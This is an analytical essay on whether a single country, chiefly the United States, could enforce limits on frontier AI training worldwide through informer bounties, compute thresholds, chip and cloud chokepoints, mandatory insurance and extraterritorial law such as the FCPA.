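# Could one country enforce AI limits worldwide by paying bounties and using its hold on chips, cloud services, talent and markets?

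## What is an AI bounty regime, and what is claimed for a single country?

An AI bounty regime is a proposed kind of law that fines forbidden AI development and pays all or part of the fine to whoever proves the offence. Supporters expect the reward to attract informers both inside and outside the offending laboratory. The idea comes from a scheme for ordinary crime by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and a handful of writers have applied it to AI since 2022. Their boldest claim is that a single powerful country, in practice the United States, could fine AI developers almost anywhere and make the fines effective. No country appears to have enacted such a law, even for its own territory.

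The law would target frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Training means repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters, its internal numbers, using a huge body of data. This requires compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips. A developer can buy the chips or rent them through a cloud service, a company that runs data centres and sells the use of them over the internet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) links ever higher capabilities to ever larger training runs, which is why many proposals for limiting AI begin with compute. Some developers keep their parameters private and sell access to the model. Others publish them, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Fining a developer for such a release would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

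### Hanson's fine-insured bounty

Robin Hanson (2018), in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, left alone the question of what should count as a crime. Legislatures would go on deciding that, and courts would go on deciding who is guilty. Hanson wanted to change who detects, prosecutes and punishes, and in a follow-up, *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019), he called the result a fine-insured bounty system. It works in this order:

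1. The state defines an offence and sets two sums for it, a fine and a bounty.
2. Everyone buys insurance against fines, up to at least a few million dollars. Insurer and client bargain over the terms. A client might accept a curfew, or let the insurer read their email, in return for a lower premium.
3. A private bounty hunter who suspects an offence pays to gather the evidence and pays to argue the case in court.
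4. If the court convicts, the hunter collects the bounty. The offender owes the fine, and the insurer pays if the offender does not.
5. The insurer then punishes the client in whatever way their contract provides.

The fine determines how much insurers will spend on preventing the offence, and the bounty determines how much hunters will spend on finding it. Hanson expects the fine to be larger, and concedes that the gap tempts hunters to accept money to stay silent. His original complaint was that police can protect one another by staying silent. Rival hunters would find this much harder, because they could earn cash by exposing anyone, including other hunters.

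Most components of the fine-insured bounty system are older than the system itself. *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*, on the policy site Extinction Bounties, traces them to Gary Becker's 1968 case for fines over prison, a 1974 proposal by Becker and George Stigler to pay enforcers out of the fines they collect, and Steven Shavell's 1986 work on offenders too poor to pay for the harm they do. Hanson uses insurance to address Shavell's problem, because without it a fine larger than the offender's savings deters no more than a fine equal to them.

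But insurance works this way only where the state can make people buy it. In *Who Vouches For You?*, a short summary of the scheme, Hanson wants anyone without an insurer to be punished severely, by something other than a fine, and wants immigrants and tourists to be insured too. This assumes that everyone concerned is inside the government's borders. A foreign laboratory that never bought a policy has no insurer to pay its fines, so a country that wanted to fine foreigners would need some other way to make them pay.

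### From litter to frontier models

Extinction Bounties, published under a pseudonym, introduces the mechanism with an example about litter. In *The Hook*, a town fines people $1,000 for dropping a candy wrapper and gives the money to the first person who reports them. Somebody notices that a $50 camera pays for itself by catching one litterer. A local firm starts selling insurance against the fine for $5 a year. After a few months the streets are clean, without the town having hired any new police.

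In principle, the same rule is easy to apply to AI. Suppose Arkansas fined anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000 and gave the money to whoever reported them. If a researcher had a hundred colleagues, any of them could profit by reporting the researcher, and most people do not have $1,000 to spare. The site's history lists Andrew Quinn's blog post *AI Bounties Revisited* (2022) among the early applications to AI. According to the same history, the argument by 2023 was roughly that even a moderate fine would discourage research if any colleague might report it.

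Extinction Bounties proposes much larger fines and a much shorter list of offences. The site says Hanson's full scheme is too strong for everyday life, where some leniency and under-enforcement are useful, and reserves it for technologies that could end civilisation. Its two-minute summary gives training a new frontier model and trying to develop a "superbug" in a laboratory as examples. Anyone in the world could earn the bounty by supplying evidence that leads to a conviction. A draft page on the size of the fine suggests $1 million per person, which bounty hunters could claim again for each further day of work.

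*The Forward*, an unfinished page on the Extinction Bounties site, describes insurers who price each client's risk and then watch the client closely through audits, logs and live data feeds, because they pay if the client offends. Yet the site has not settled whether the law should require this insurance, and it tentatively proposes ordinary jail for offenders who cannot pay. Its proposal for AI may therefore be a bounty regime without the compulsory insurance that gave Hanson's version its name. That change is modest inside one country, where the state can jail people who do not pay, but it matters more abroad, where the state can neither compel insurance nor easily make an arrest.

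The word "bounty" has another meaning in AI safety. In a report written in the first half of 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed that AI laboratories pay outsiders for finding dangerous flaws in their models. The laboratories would either hold open contests with a panel of judges or privately invite trusted testers. The report estimated that a trial would cost up to $500,000. Laboratories in those programmes invite the search and pay for it willingly, whereas in a bounty regime the laboratory is the accused and the bounty comes out of its fine.

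### Why large secret projects leak

Much of the case for bounties concerns groups that are trying to hide. In Extinction Bounties' *The Gist*, each participant owes a separate fine, and a participant may be the informer. Suppose that 100 people work on a forbidden model, each owes $1 million, and the first informer receives all the fines. A team member who informs first pays $1 million, gets it back, and receives $99 million from the others, provided that somebody can actually collect the fines. *The Gist* treats this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does best by betraying the rest before somebody else does. In Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, by contrast, an offender who comes forward quickly owes a smaller fine, and nobody receives a bounty.

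The arithmetic behind the claim is short. Let each of *n* people report the project with probability *p*, independently of the others. One person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance that at least one person talks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one does is 63%. At 3% each, it is about 95%. For a team of ten at 1% each, it is less than 10%, so the argument applies well only to big projects, which include frontier training.

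Independence is a strong assumption, though, and it probably fails where the proposal most depends on it, because colleagues share an employer, a government and often an opinion about whether their work is dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's home state punishes informers so harshly that nobody reports, and that otherwise each person reports with probability 6%. The average is still 3% per person, but the chance of exposure falls from about 95% to about 50%, because in half the cases everyone stays silent.

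*n* should be the number of people who hold usable proof, which can be far smaller than the number of employees. An engineer who maintains the cooling system may not know how large a training run is, and a careful developer could limit that knowledge to a few people. A tip must also hold up in court, since the bounty depends on a conviction.

Secrecy may not be the main obstacle in the foreign case, because a company that sells a frontier model to the public has already disclosed that it trained one. Informers could still establish how much compute the developer used and which individuals took part, but a 95% chance of exposure isn't needed to learn that the training took place. The formula becomes important later, if the law has frightened developers into hiding their work.

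### What the law would forbid

An informer has to know what counts as a violation. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* treats existing models as acceptable, along with products and teams of software agents built on top of them, but calls training a more powerful underlying model "probably fine-worthy". The page recommends leaving the details "a little fuzzy", and developers who don't know exactly where the limit is may stay well below it. But this vagueness also has a serious drawback. *The Catches*, the site's own page of objections, admits that massive fines for poorly defined violations could scare researchers away from useful work, including work on AI safety. The set of "existing" models also grows over time, so a law that took effect three years late would allow everything developers had released in the meantime.

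The site is inconsistent about what it would outlaw. *The Goal* comes close to a ban on stronger models. *Making It Global*, its page on international enforcement, describes a treaty against training exceptionally powerful systems "without strict safety verifications", which sounds more like a licence. The difference may be small on the site's own premises. A page of background assumptions calls it "almost certainly fundamentally impossible" to align a superintelligence, that is, to ensure that an AI far more capable than people reliably pursues human aims. Anyone who believes that will expect no such system to pass the verification. Governments that don't believe it would think they were voting for a licensing scheme rather than a ban.

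A more workable offence would be training above a set amount of compute without approval. The statute could set the limit at, say, 10^26 arithmetic operations in one training run, and an informer could prove a breach with chip purchases, cloud invoices and machine logs. *Compute Thresholds*, a proposal for preventing accidents during training, sets similar limits. Inspectors would oversee large runs and could pause them, and runs above the "Horizon threshold" would be forbidden by default. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement that would cap the size of training runs. Washington and Beijing would take the lead, and the draft relies heavily on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

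*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* identifies President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, as the first working example of a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 also includes one, and California's legislature approved a third in Senate Bill 1047, which never became law. All three used compute to decide which developers or models would be subject to extra duties. None made exceeding the threshold a crime punishable by a fine paid to an informer.

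Many specialists would dislike a rule based on compute alone. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts generally agreed that different purposes call for different thresholds, based on measures such as model capabilities and estimates of harm as well as training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* likewise advises regulators to update the compute figure and combine it with other metrics. That advice is sensible for a regulator that can ask questions and use judgment, but it suits a bounty regime less well. An informer can photograph an invoice, but proving that a model had passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities would take expert testing, and the developer might be the only one able to do it. A bounty law would probably have to rely on training compute, the cruder measure, and would therefore punish some harmless large runs and miss some dangerous small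 ones.

### Treaty, coalition or one superpower

*Making It Global* describes three ways to take a bounty regime beyond one country. The best case is a treaty as ambitious as those on nuclear arms, in which the signatories agree on what to prohibit. Failing that, a coalition such as the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could pass matching laws, and its combined weight would press the holdouts to join. The last resort, which the page calls "tough love", is for one superpower to act alone.

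That last route relies on extraterritorial law, meaning law that a country applies to conduct outside its borders. The United States would declare that anyone who operates on its soil or does business with its citizens must obey its AI rules. Violators, including foreign nationals, would owe enormous fines to whoever reported them, wherever the offence took place. Extinction Bounties points out that the United States already reaches abroad in this way through its anti-corruption law, the dollar's role in financial crime cases, sanctions and export controls. Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users.

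The argument is strongest when foreign developers depend on the enforcing country, the one that applies its bounty regime to people and firms abroad. Suppose a foreign frontier developer cannot stay at the frontier without American chips or cloud services, and also wants American researchers, customers and investors. The United States could then enforce its rules without sending officers overseas. It would collect what it could from assets, insurers and people within its power, and for the rest it could threaten to cut the developer off from its goods, services, finance and customers. Informers in the developer's own country would supply evidence, because anyone can claim the reward. Insurers that work across borders would apply the same standards in countries that never passed the law. Extinction Bounties adds that the targets are few, perhaps several thousand top researchers worldwide.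 It describes war over them as very unlikely and suggests that some governments might quietly welcome a lower risk without having to legislate for it.

Legal scholarship on subjects other than AI lends the general idea some support. *Unilateral Corporate Regulation* argues that reliance on treaties has obscured how much states can do alone, and that one country's rules can often constrain corporate behaviour abroad. Verdier explains why certain states take on enforcement worldwide. Enforcement across borders benefits everybody, so most states leave it to others. The states that take it on have large resources, existing agencies and control over hubs that international business must pass through, and they also keep the penalties and spread their own laws. But in Verdier's account their power depends on those hubs, so a state would lose much of its reach if it lost control of them or its targets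 found a way around them.

*Making It Global* opens with the same warning, that if only one or two countries adopt the policy, risky projects "can simply shift elsewhere", perhaps to governments that see them as an economic or strategic prize. A few paragraphs later, it says that one country could enforce the regime across a substantial part of the AI world. It concludes that bounties depend on "some limited level of international cooperation", whereas another page on the site says that enforcement does not need any. The warning is compatible with single-country enforcement only if projects that move still depend on the enforcing country. A laboratory that leaves California for Singapore escapes a law that applies to California, but if it still trains on American chips and sells to American customers, it remains subject to a law that covers those chips and sales.

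## When would a foreign developer obey?

A foreign developer that depends on American chips and customers can obey American AI rules or break them and risk punishment. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the usual economic analysis of such a choice, in which a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If the probability of conviction is *p* and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum *f*, someone indifferent to risk expects to lose *p* × *f*. The offence stops being worthwhile once that product exceeds the gain.

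For such an offender, a 10% chance of a $10 billion fine deters as much as a guaranteed $1 billion fine. Much of the appeal of very large fines is that they let a government spend less on detection. Hanson's rule in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* uses the same trade-off, setting the fine at the harm an offence does divided by the chance of being caught, plus the costs of enforcement. An offence that does $1 billion of harm and has a 25% chance of being caught would carry a fine of $4 billion before enforcement costs.

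Applied to AI, the rule gives a fine that nobody could pay, because supporters of a bounty regime believe the forbidden work could end civilisation. Hanson also wants offenders to pay for the harm they do, so someone who gained more than that would offend and pay the fine. A government that wants to stop the work entirely only has to make it unprofitable, which requires knowing the developer's gain.

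### The compliance condition

A developer abroad may keep most of its assets where the enforcing country cannot seize them, but it may also value its dealings with that country. Becker's condition then becomes

*p* × (*C* + *V*) > *G*,

and the developer obeys when this holds. The terms are:

- *G*, the developer's gain from the forbidden work, over and above what it would earn by obeying.
- *p*, the chance that the enforcing country proves the offence and imposes the penalties.
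- *C*, the collectable fine, which is the smaller of the fine and the assets within reach, including any insurer's.
- *V*, the value of lost access, meaning what the developer would lose if the enforcing country cut it off from its goods, services, finance and customers.

The condition simplifies by using one probability for both penalties, although a government may be able to cut off a company's access on weaker evidence than a court would require for a fine. *G* and *V* can also overlap. If the developer expects to earn most of its gain from American customers, losing access removes that income too, and the sum should count it only once.

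It also assumes a developer that is indifferent to risk. Becker cited studies of seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually affected offending more than the size of the punishment did, and showed that this pattern implies offenders who like risk. Founders of AI companies may like risk too. If so, they would sometimes defy penalties large enough to deter a developer that is indifferent to it.

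### A worked example

Suppose a foreign developer would gain $2 billion from a forbidden training run, the fine is $1 billion, and the enforcing country has an even chance of proving the offence. The informer receives 20% of whatever the country collects. The table shows three situations, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Before restructuring | Assets moved, access still valuable | After full restructuring |
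|---|---|---|---|
| Assets within reach | $300 million | $0 | $0 |
| Value of access | $5 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss | $2.65 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Developer's choice | Obeys | Obeys | Defies |
| Bounty if convicted | $60 million | $0 | $0 |

The developer stands to gain $2 billion by disobeying. Before it moves its assets and finds other suppliers and customers, its expected loss is 0.5 × ($0.3 billion + $5 billion), or $2.65 billion, so it obeys. Only $150 million of that loss comes from the fine. After it has made these changes, its expected loss is $250 million, so it disobeys.

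The middle column matters most for the proposal. It describes a developer that has moved its money out of reach but still needs American chips and customers. The threat of losing them is enough to make it obey, but cutting off access produces no money to share, so the bounty would pay an informer nothing.

That might not matter if the enforcing country could detect the offence without informers. In the middle column, the developer obeys as long as *p* is above 40%. If the prospect of $60 million kept *p* at 50%, and *p* falls to 30% without it, the expected loss drops to $1.5 billion and the developer disobeys. A bounty that adds almost nothing to the penalty can therefore still decide the outcome by making detection more likely. But for a company that openly sells its new model, *p* may be high whether or not anyone is paid.

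The same difficulty arises with smuggled chips. An American bill would reward people who report export violations, but *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief on the bill from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concedes that informers have little incentive to report companies the United States cannot effectively penalise.

The enforcing country could pay informers out of taxes instead. This may be the simplest fix, and a $60 million reward is small compared with the dangers that supporters describe. But it would remove a safeguard, because the reward could then exceed the fine. Hanson warns in *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing* that such a bounty can induce crime, since people on both sides of a case can arrange an offence and share the proceeds. A frontier training run costs too much to stage for $60 million. But a developer that had already decided to defy the law, and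 had nothing left to lose in America, could have a friend report it and collect the reward.

### Why a larger fine may add nothing

Legislators can't put more pressure on a defiant developer by raising the fine above what the enforcing country can collect. In the example, the country can collect only $300 million, so raising the fine from $1 billion to $100 billion changes nothing.

Economists call it the judgment-proof problem when someone could owe more in damages than they can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 debt for an accident exactly like a debt of $30,000. Companies behave similarly in Shavell's model. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only what it has.

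Shavell found the problem less severe when the law penalises only carelessness than when it makes people pay for any harm they cause. Under the first rule, someone who takes proper care owes nothing, so even a person of modest means has a strong reason to be careful. A bounty regime has the same advantage, because a developer that stays below the training limit owes nothing. The penalties only have to exceed *G* divided by *p*, which is $4 billion in the example, rather than approach the cost of a catastrophe.

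An unpaid fine might still have some effect. If it remained as a debt, the developer would risk seizure whenever it brought money into the enforcing country, so future access would be worth less to a company that had already broken the rules. The threat works only on a developer that expects to want that access, so it belongs with *V* rather than *C*.

Developers can also reduce the assets within reach of a fine. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, notes that firms can sometimes shield assets from liability. In the example, a developer planning to offend would move its $300 million abroad if doing so cost less than the $150 million it expected to save. With a fine of only $100 million, the expected saving would be $50 million. Raising the fine towards the value of the assets within reach strengthens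 deterrence for a while, but also gives the developer more reason to move them.

### Insurance as a condition of access

Hanson proposes insurance for offenders who cannot pay their fines. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* predicts that private insurers would "quickly emerge" to cover most people for whatever the law forbids. Shavell's 1986 analysis gives a reason to doubt that developers who couldn't pay the full fine would buy this insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. The same is true of the foreign developer in the example, which has $300 million and faces a $1 billion fine.

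Compulsory insurance can fix this under conditions that Shavell works out in the later paper. An uninsured person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. Requiring $500,000 of cover raises that to a $5,000 premium, which discourages people from taking up the activity too lightly. If the insurer can observe how careful its clients are and charges accordingly, the requirement also makes them more careful. If it can't, the cover makes them less careful, and the state may do better to require a minimum level of assets instead.

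The enforcing country cannot order a company in Singapore to buy insurance, but it can refuse to deal with companies that have none. The United States already does something similar with ships. The US Coast Guard's *About Vessel Certification* describes a program meant to make those responsible for water pollution pay to clean it up. According to Shoreline's *COFR Solutions*, a guide from a company that provides the guarantees, operators of vessels above a certain size need a Certificate of Financial Responsibility to use American waters. An owner can live and keep its money anywhere because a guarantor has agreed to pay.

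The requirement has become routine. SIGCo's *Changes to the Processing of Urgent Applications* (2025), a circular from another guarantor, advises owners to enter all their vessels in advance, because the authorities may decline entry if an application misses the 21-day deadline. SIGCo charges $500 a year to keep a vessel's guaranty valid, which it says covers administrative costs.

An AI version would make more of the fine collectable by requiring insurance as a condition of access. If every foreign developer that bought American chips or cloud services had to carry $1 billion of cover from an insurer with assets in the United States, the collectable fine in the example would rise from $300 million to $1 billion, and the bounty from $60 million to $200 million. A developer could no longer deprive the informer of the bounty by moving its own assets abroad. This is probably the best way to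 save the bounty part of the proposal.

The comparison with shipping is imperfect because a developer chooses to start a training run, while shipowners don't choose to have oil spills. A developer could buy insurance intending to break the law the next day, so an insurer would want collateral, close monitoring or a way to recover what it paid out. Recovering money from a foreign developer would be as hard for the insurer as for the state. The law would also have to permit the policies, and Shavell notes that nobody can buy liability insurance against criminal fines and certain civil penalties.

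Cost is another difference. For a developer with a 10% chance of paying a $1 billion fine in a given year, a fair premium would be $100 million. After the full restructuring in the example, access is worth only $500 million. An insurer that knew the developer would break the rules and face a 50% chance of conviction would charge at least that much, so the developer would give up access instead. Compulsory insurance therefore helps only while the developer still wants the access that the enforcing country can withhold.

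Insurers may also fail to restrain their clients. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and funded safety research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-ticking. It concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer but is unlikely to do so without government intervention. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the answer. The paper recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably covered by one specialised insurer that the major developers own jointly.

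That arrangement would be awkward for foreign developers. A Chinese company might have to show its training records to an insurer owned by its American competitors. Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers a company sets up to cover only itself. An insurer controlled by the developer's home government would raise a similar problem, because the enforcing country again could not reach the assets it needed to collect from.

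Trout writes mainly about accidents, for which an insurer pays after the damage. A bounty regime imposes a fine for the training run itself, so the payment would be due before any catastrophe. The fine is also easier to insure because the statute sets the amount in advance, so nobody has to estimate the cost of a disaster that has never happened.

Shavell also mentions a remedy that needs no insurer, extending liability to someone who has assets and can control the offender. An American cloud company that rented computers to a foreign developer could be liable for the developer's fine. The United States could collect from the company, and the company can see roughly how much compute each customer uses. But many cloud companies would turn away risky foreign customers, and the rule would not affect a developer that trained on its own chips.

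### Watching and cutting off

The single-country claim therefore depends largely on how a government can make losing access both likely and damaging. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that international networks for money and information tend to develop hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over one can use it to coerce people elsewhere.

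The state can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In the compliance condition, watching raises *p* and cutting off access provides *V*. Neither requires the developer to have assets within the state's reach. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no American presence, but they still had force because those firms needed the global financial network.

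Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. The United States could obtain information from SWIFT and have other countries cut off from it, but only as long as its allies agreed. American agencies could obtain information from the big online companies without asking the allies, but the United States lacked the domestic institutions to shut other states out of the internet. A government with a hub on its territory also needed legal powers over it, and where several countries shared control, it needed their cooperation.

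A cloud service is much like a hub of this kind, since its owner can both observe customers and disconnect them. Chips fit less well, because the seller knows who bought them but may lose track after a resale, and cutting off future supplies does not disable the chips a developer already has. The theory fits researchers and customers even less. Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a hub from the power that comes with a large domestic market, and they exclude ordinary commodity markets where buyers have many suppliers and need no shared network.

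Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that leading a market is also not enough, and that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. He puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%, which would qualify. A foreign developer that could buy something almost as good elsewhere would lose much less, because *V* is the cost of switching, regardless of the American supplier's size.

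Hubs also make the bounty less necessary. If the enforcing country can see a large training run in a cloud company's records, it does not need to pay an engineer to report it. Informers are most valuable when the country can't see the training run through a hub, such as when it takes place in a private data centre full of resold chips. But the enforcing country is also least likely to have assets it can seize in such cases.

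### When a state supports the developer

A government that regards advanced AI as a strategic prize can change every term in the condition. It can add subsidies or contracts to *G*, lower *p* by threatening informers and withholding evidence, and compensate the developer for a fine or lost sales. Trout calls a related problem "charity hazard", in which a company that may get a government bailout expects to lose less and so has less reason to be careful.

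Before restructuring, the developer has $300 million within the enforcing country's reach and access worth $5 billion. Suppose its government adds $1 billion to the gain from breaking the limits and promises to refund half of any loss. The gain rises to $3 billion and the expected loss falls from $2.65 billion to about $1.3 billion, so a developer that would have obeyed breaks the limits instead. The enforcing country would need penalties worth more than $12 billion to deter it.

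A government can replace a developer's lost revenue, but it cannot buy chips that nobody will sell. Becker observed that prison, unlike a fine, reduces crime partly because people cannot commit most offences while they are inside. Denying chips or cloud services can work the same way. If the developer cannot train the model without them, it has to comply, even if it and its government would accept the penalty. Losing customers does not prevent training, because a developer with enough public money can train a model that it never sells.

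Becker also noted that most punishments other than fines hurt the rest of society as well as the offender. When the United States cuts off a foreign developer, American companies lose a customer, and the developer's government may retaliate. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, Farrell writes that the United States is no longer the only power with chokepoints, and quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's complaint that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths. A state-backed developer may therefore doubt that the United States would carry out its threat. If the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance of being cut off after the offence is proved, $5 billion of access counts as $2.5 billion. The expected loss in the original example is then $1.4 billion, and the developer defies the law even without restructuring.

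## Could the enforcing country lawfully fine foreigners, and collect?

To take even $300 million from a foreign developer, the United States would need three separate legal powers: to make a law that covers conduct abroad, to bring the developer before a court, and to collect what the court orders. A country can have one of these powers and lack the next, as happened in the litigation that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025). In 2015 a New York jury found the organisation and the Palestinian Authority liable for attacks in Israel under a law written for terrorism abroad, and the award came to $655.5 million. An appeals court cancelled the award the next year because the trial court had no authority over the defendants.

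### Making law for conduct abroad

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States. The Supreme Court's reasons are that applying American law abroad can cause international discord and that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind (quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Courts Retreat from Applying Major Federal Statutes to Extraterritorial Activity*). Sullivan and Benish note that in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a securities fraud case, the Court told judges to apply the presumption "in all cases".

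*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the test that US courts now use. A court first asks whether the statute clearly indicates that it applies abroad. If it doesn't, the court identifies the statute's focus and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) reviews the test's first ten years.

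Suppose Congress banned training runs above 10^26 operations without mentioning foreign countries. A Singaporean company that trained on rented servers in Virginia would break the law, because the training happened in the United States. If it used servers in Singapore, the ban probably wouldn't apply, even if the company sold the model to Americans. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), five justices confined the federal trademark statute to infringing conduct in the United States, although some of the foreign defendants' goods ended up there.

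Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that says the law applies abroad. The money-laundering statute, for example, expressly applies "outside the United States" when the offender is American. But the sentence would have to cover the bounty as well as the offence. In *RJR Nabisco*, the Supreme Court held that the criminal part of the racketeering law covered some foreign conduct, but ruled four to three that private plaintiffs could sue only over injuries inside the United States. If informers had to sue for their bounties, a law that extended only the offence abroad might leave them without a claim.

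Clear statutory language would satisfy an American judge, but other governments could still object. States usually justify criminal laws by where the conduct took place or by the offender's nationality, and neither would give the United States a claim over a Singaporean company training AI in Singapore. The United States would have to argue that the danger crosses borders, and governments that doubt the danger would not accept that argument.

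### The bribery precedent

The first example Extinction Bounties gives of American law working abroad is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which forbids bribing foreign officials to win or keep business. The Justice Department enforces it together with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Their joint guide, the U.S. Department of Justice and SEC's *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, explains whom it covers:

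- companies with securities on an American exchange, or that must file reports with the SEC, wherever they are based;
- American citizens, residents and businesses;
- anyone else who does something to further a bribe while on American territory.

At the end of 2015, 923 foreign companies had registered with the SEC. The Act also covers employees and agents of the companies in these groups.

The proposed AI law would go further than the FCPA, since it would bind anyone who does business with American citizens. If a Chinese developer with no American listing sold subscriptions to Americans from Hangzhou, those sales alone would not bring it under the FCPA. The British Bribery Act is a closer model because, according to *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, it applies to any foreign firm that carries on part of its business in the United Kingdom.

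Nine of the ten largest FCPA penalties in the article fell on foreign companies. The United States often lets a company subtract what it pays to other governments for the same bribes, so the announced penalty can be far larger than the amount paid to the United States. The table lists six of those nine.

| Company | Home | Announced US penalty | Kept by the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrobras (2018) | Brazil | $2.64 billion | $171 million |
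| Odebrecht (2016) | Brazil | $2.6 billion | $93 million |
| Airbus (2020) | France and the Netherlands | $2.09 billion | $295 million |
| Ericsson (2019) | Sweden | $1.06 billion | $1.06 billion |
| MTS (2019) | Russia | $850 million | $850 million |
| Siemens (2008) | Germany | $800 million | $800 million |

Across all nine, the United States kept about $4.3 billion of the $13.2 billion announced. This is good evidence that it can collect large sums from foreign companies, even a Russian one, when the law gives it a hold on them.

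The United States usually had a hold on these companies because their shares were listed there. A company that wants to keep selling shares in New York has a strong reason to settle, and most of these cases ended in negotiated agreements. Foreign governments had also accepted that the conduct was wrong. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which had 44 parties by mid-2020, obliges its members to outlaw foreign bribery, whereas no similar treaty outlaws training a large AI model. American negotiators also secured language in the convention that lets several countries prosecute the same bribe. Until about 2015 most members left enforcement to the United States, which helps to explain why one country's law came to work almost everywhere.

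The United States has sometimes acted against a reluctant home government. In 2006 Britain stopped its investigation into payments by the arms company BAE to Saudi officials. American prosecutors opened their own, and BAE paid $400 million. But Britain had at least agreed in principle that foreign bribery was a crime. A government subsidising its national AI laboratory would not have agreed to anything similar about training runs.

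The case of Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company, shows how little might be left for an informer. The company's ties to the United States included meetings that two employees held in Miami to further its bribery scheme. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Odebrecht and Braskem Plead Guilty*, the company agreed that $4.5 billion was the appropriate fine but said it could pay only $2.6 billion. Brazil was to receive 80% of the principal, and Switzerland and the United States 10% each. If an informer had received a fifth of the $93 million that the United States kept, the bounty would have been under $19 million, or about 0.4% of the $4.5 billion fine. Cooperation with other governments brings in evidence and assets from abroad, but those governments expect a share.

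The FCPA is harder to apply to foreign individuals. Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive at the French engineering company Alstom, allegedly approved payments to consultants, knowing they would bribe Indonesian officials. He emailed and telephoned colleagues in the United States but did not travel there during the scheme. In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), the Second Circuit appeals court ruled that prosecutors could not use conspiracy law to reach a foreigner whom the Act did not cover. A jury later convicted Hoskins as an agent of Alstom's American subsidiary, but the trial judge acquitted him and the appeals court upheld the acquittal in 2022. Steptoe's *Hoskins II Second Circuit Further Muddies Co-Conspirator/Agent Liability Under FCPA* explains that the subsidiary had not hired him and could not fire him or set his pay.

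A federal judge in Illinois disagreed with the 2018 ruling and allowed a similar conspiracy charge against Dmytro Firtash, a Ukrainian businessman, and the official guide treats the ruling as limited to the Second Circuit, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ and SEC Publish Second Edition of "A Resource Guide"*. Hoskins won because of how Congress had worded the statute, so an AI law could avoid the problem by explicitly covering foreign researchers who knowingly help with a forbidden run. Still, even with a large body of law and decades of practice, it was unclear whether the United States could prosecute one British executive. Enforcement can also lapse when the law is broad. The Trump administration suspended FCPA enforcement in February 2025, and the pace was still slow in early 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Spring Review 2026* (2026).

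### Law that follows the chip

American export controls can reach foreign companies that have no listing, office or employees in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls apply to certain goods that foreigners make abroad. *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, dates the rule to 1959. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most export controls, lists the conditions in *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules* (2024). A foreign product can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The product's destination or intended user also matters. A Taiwanese factory that makes chips on American machines may therefore need an American licence to ship them to a Chinese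 customer.

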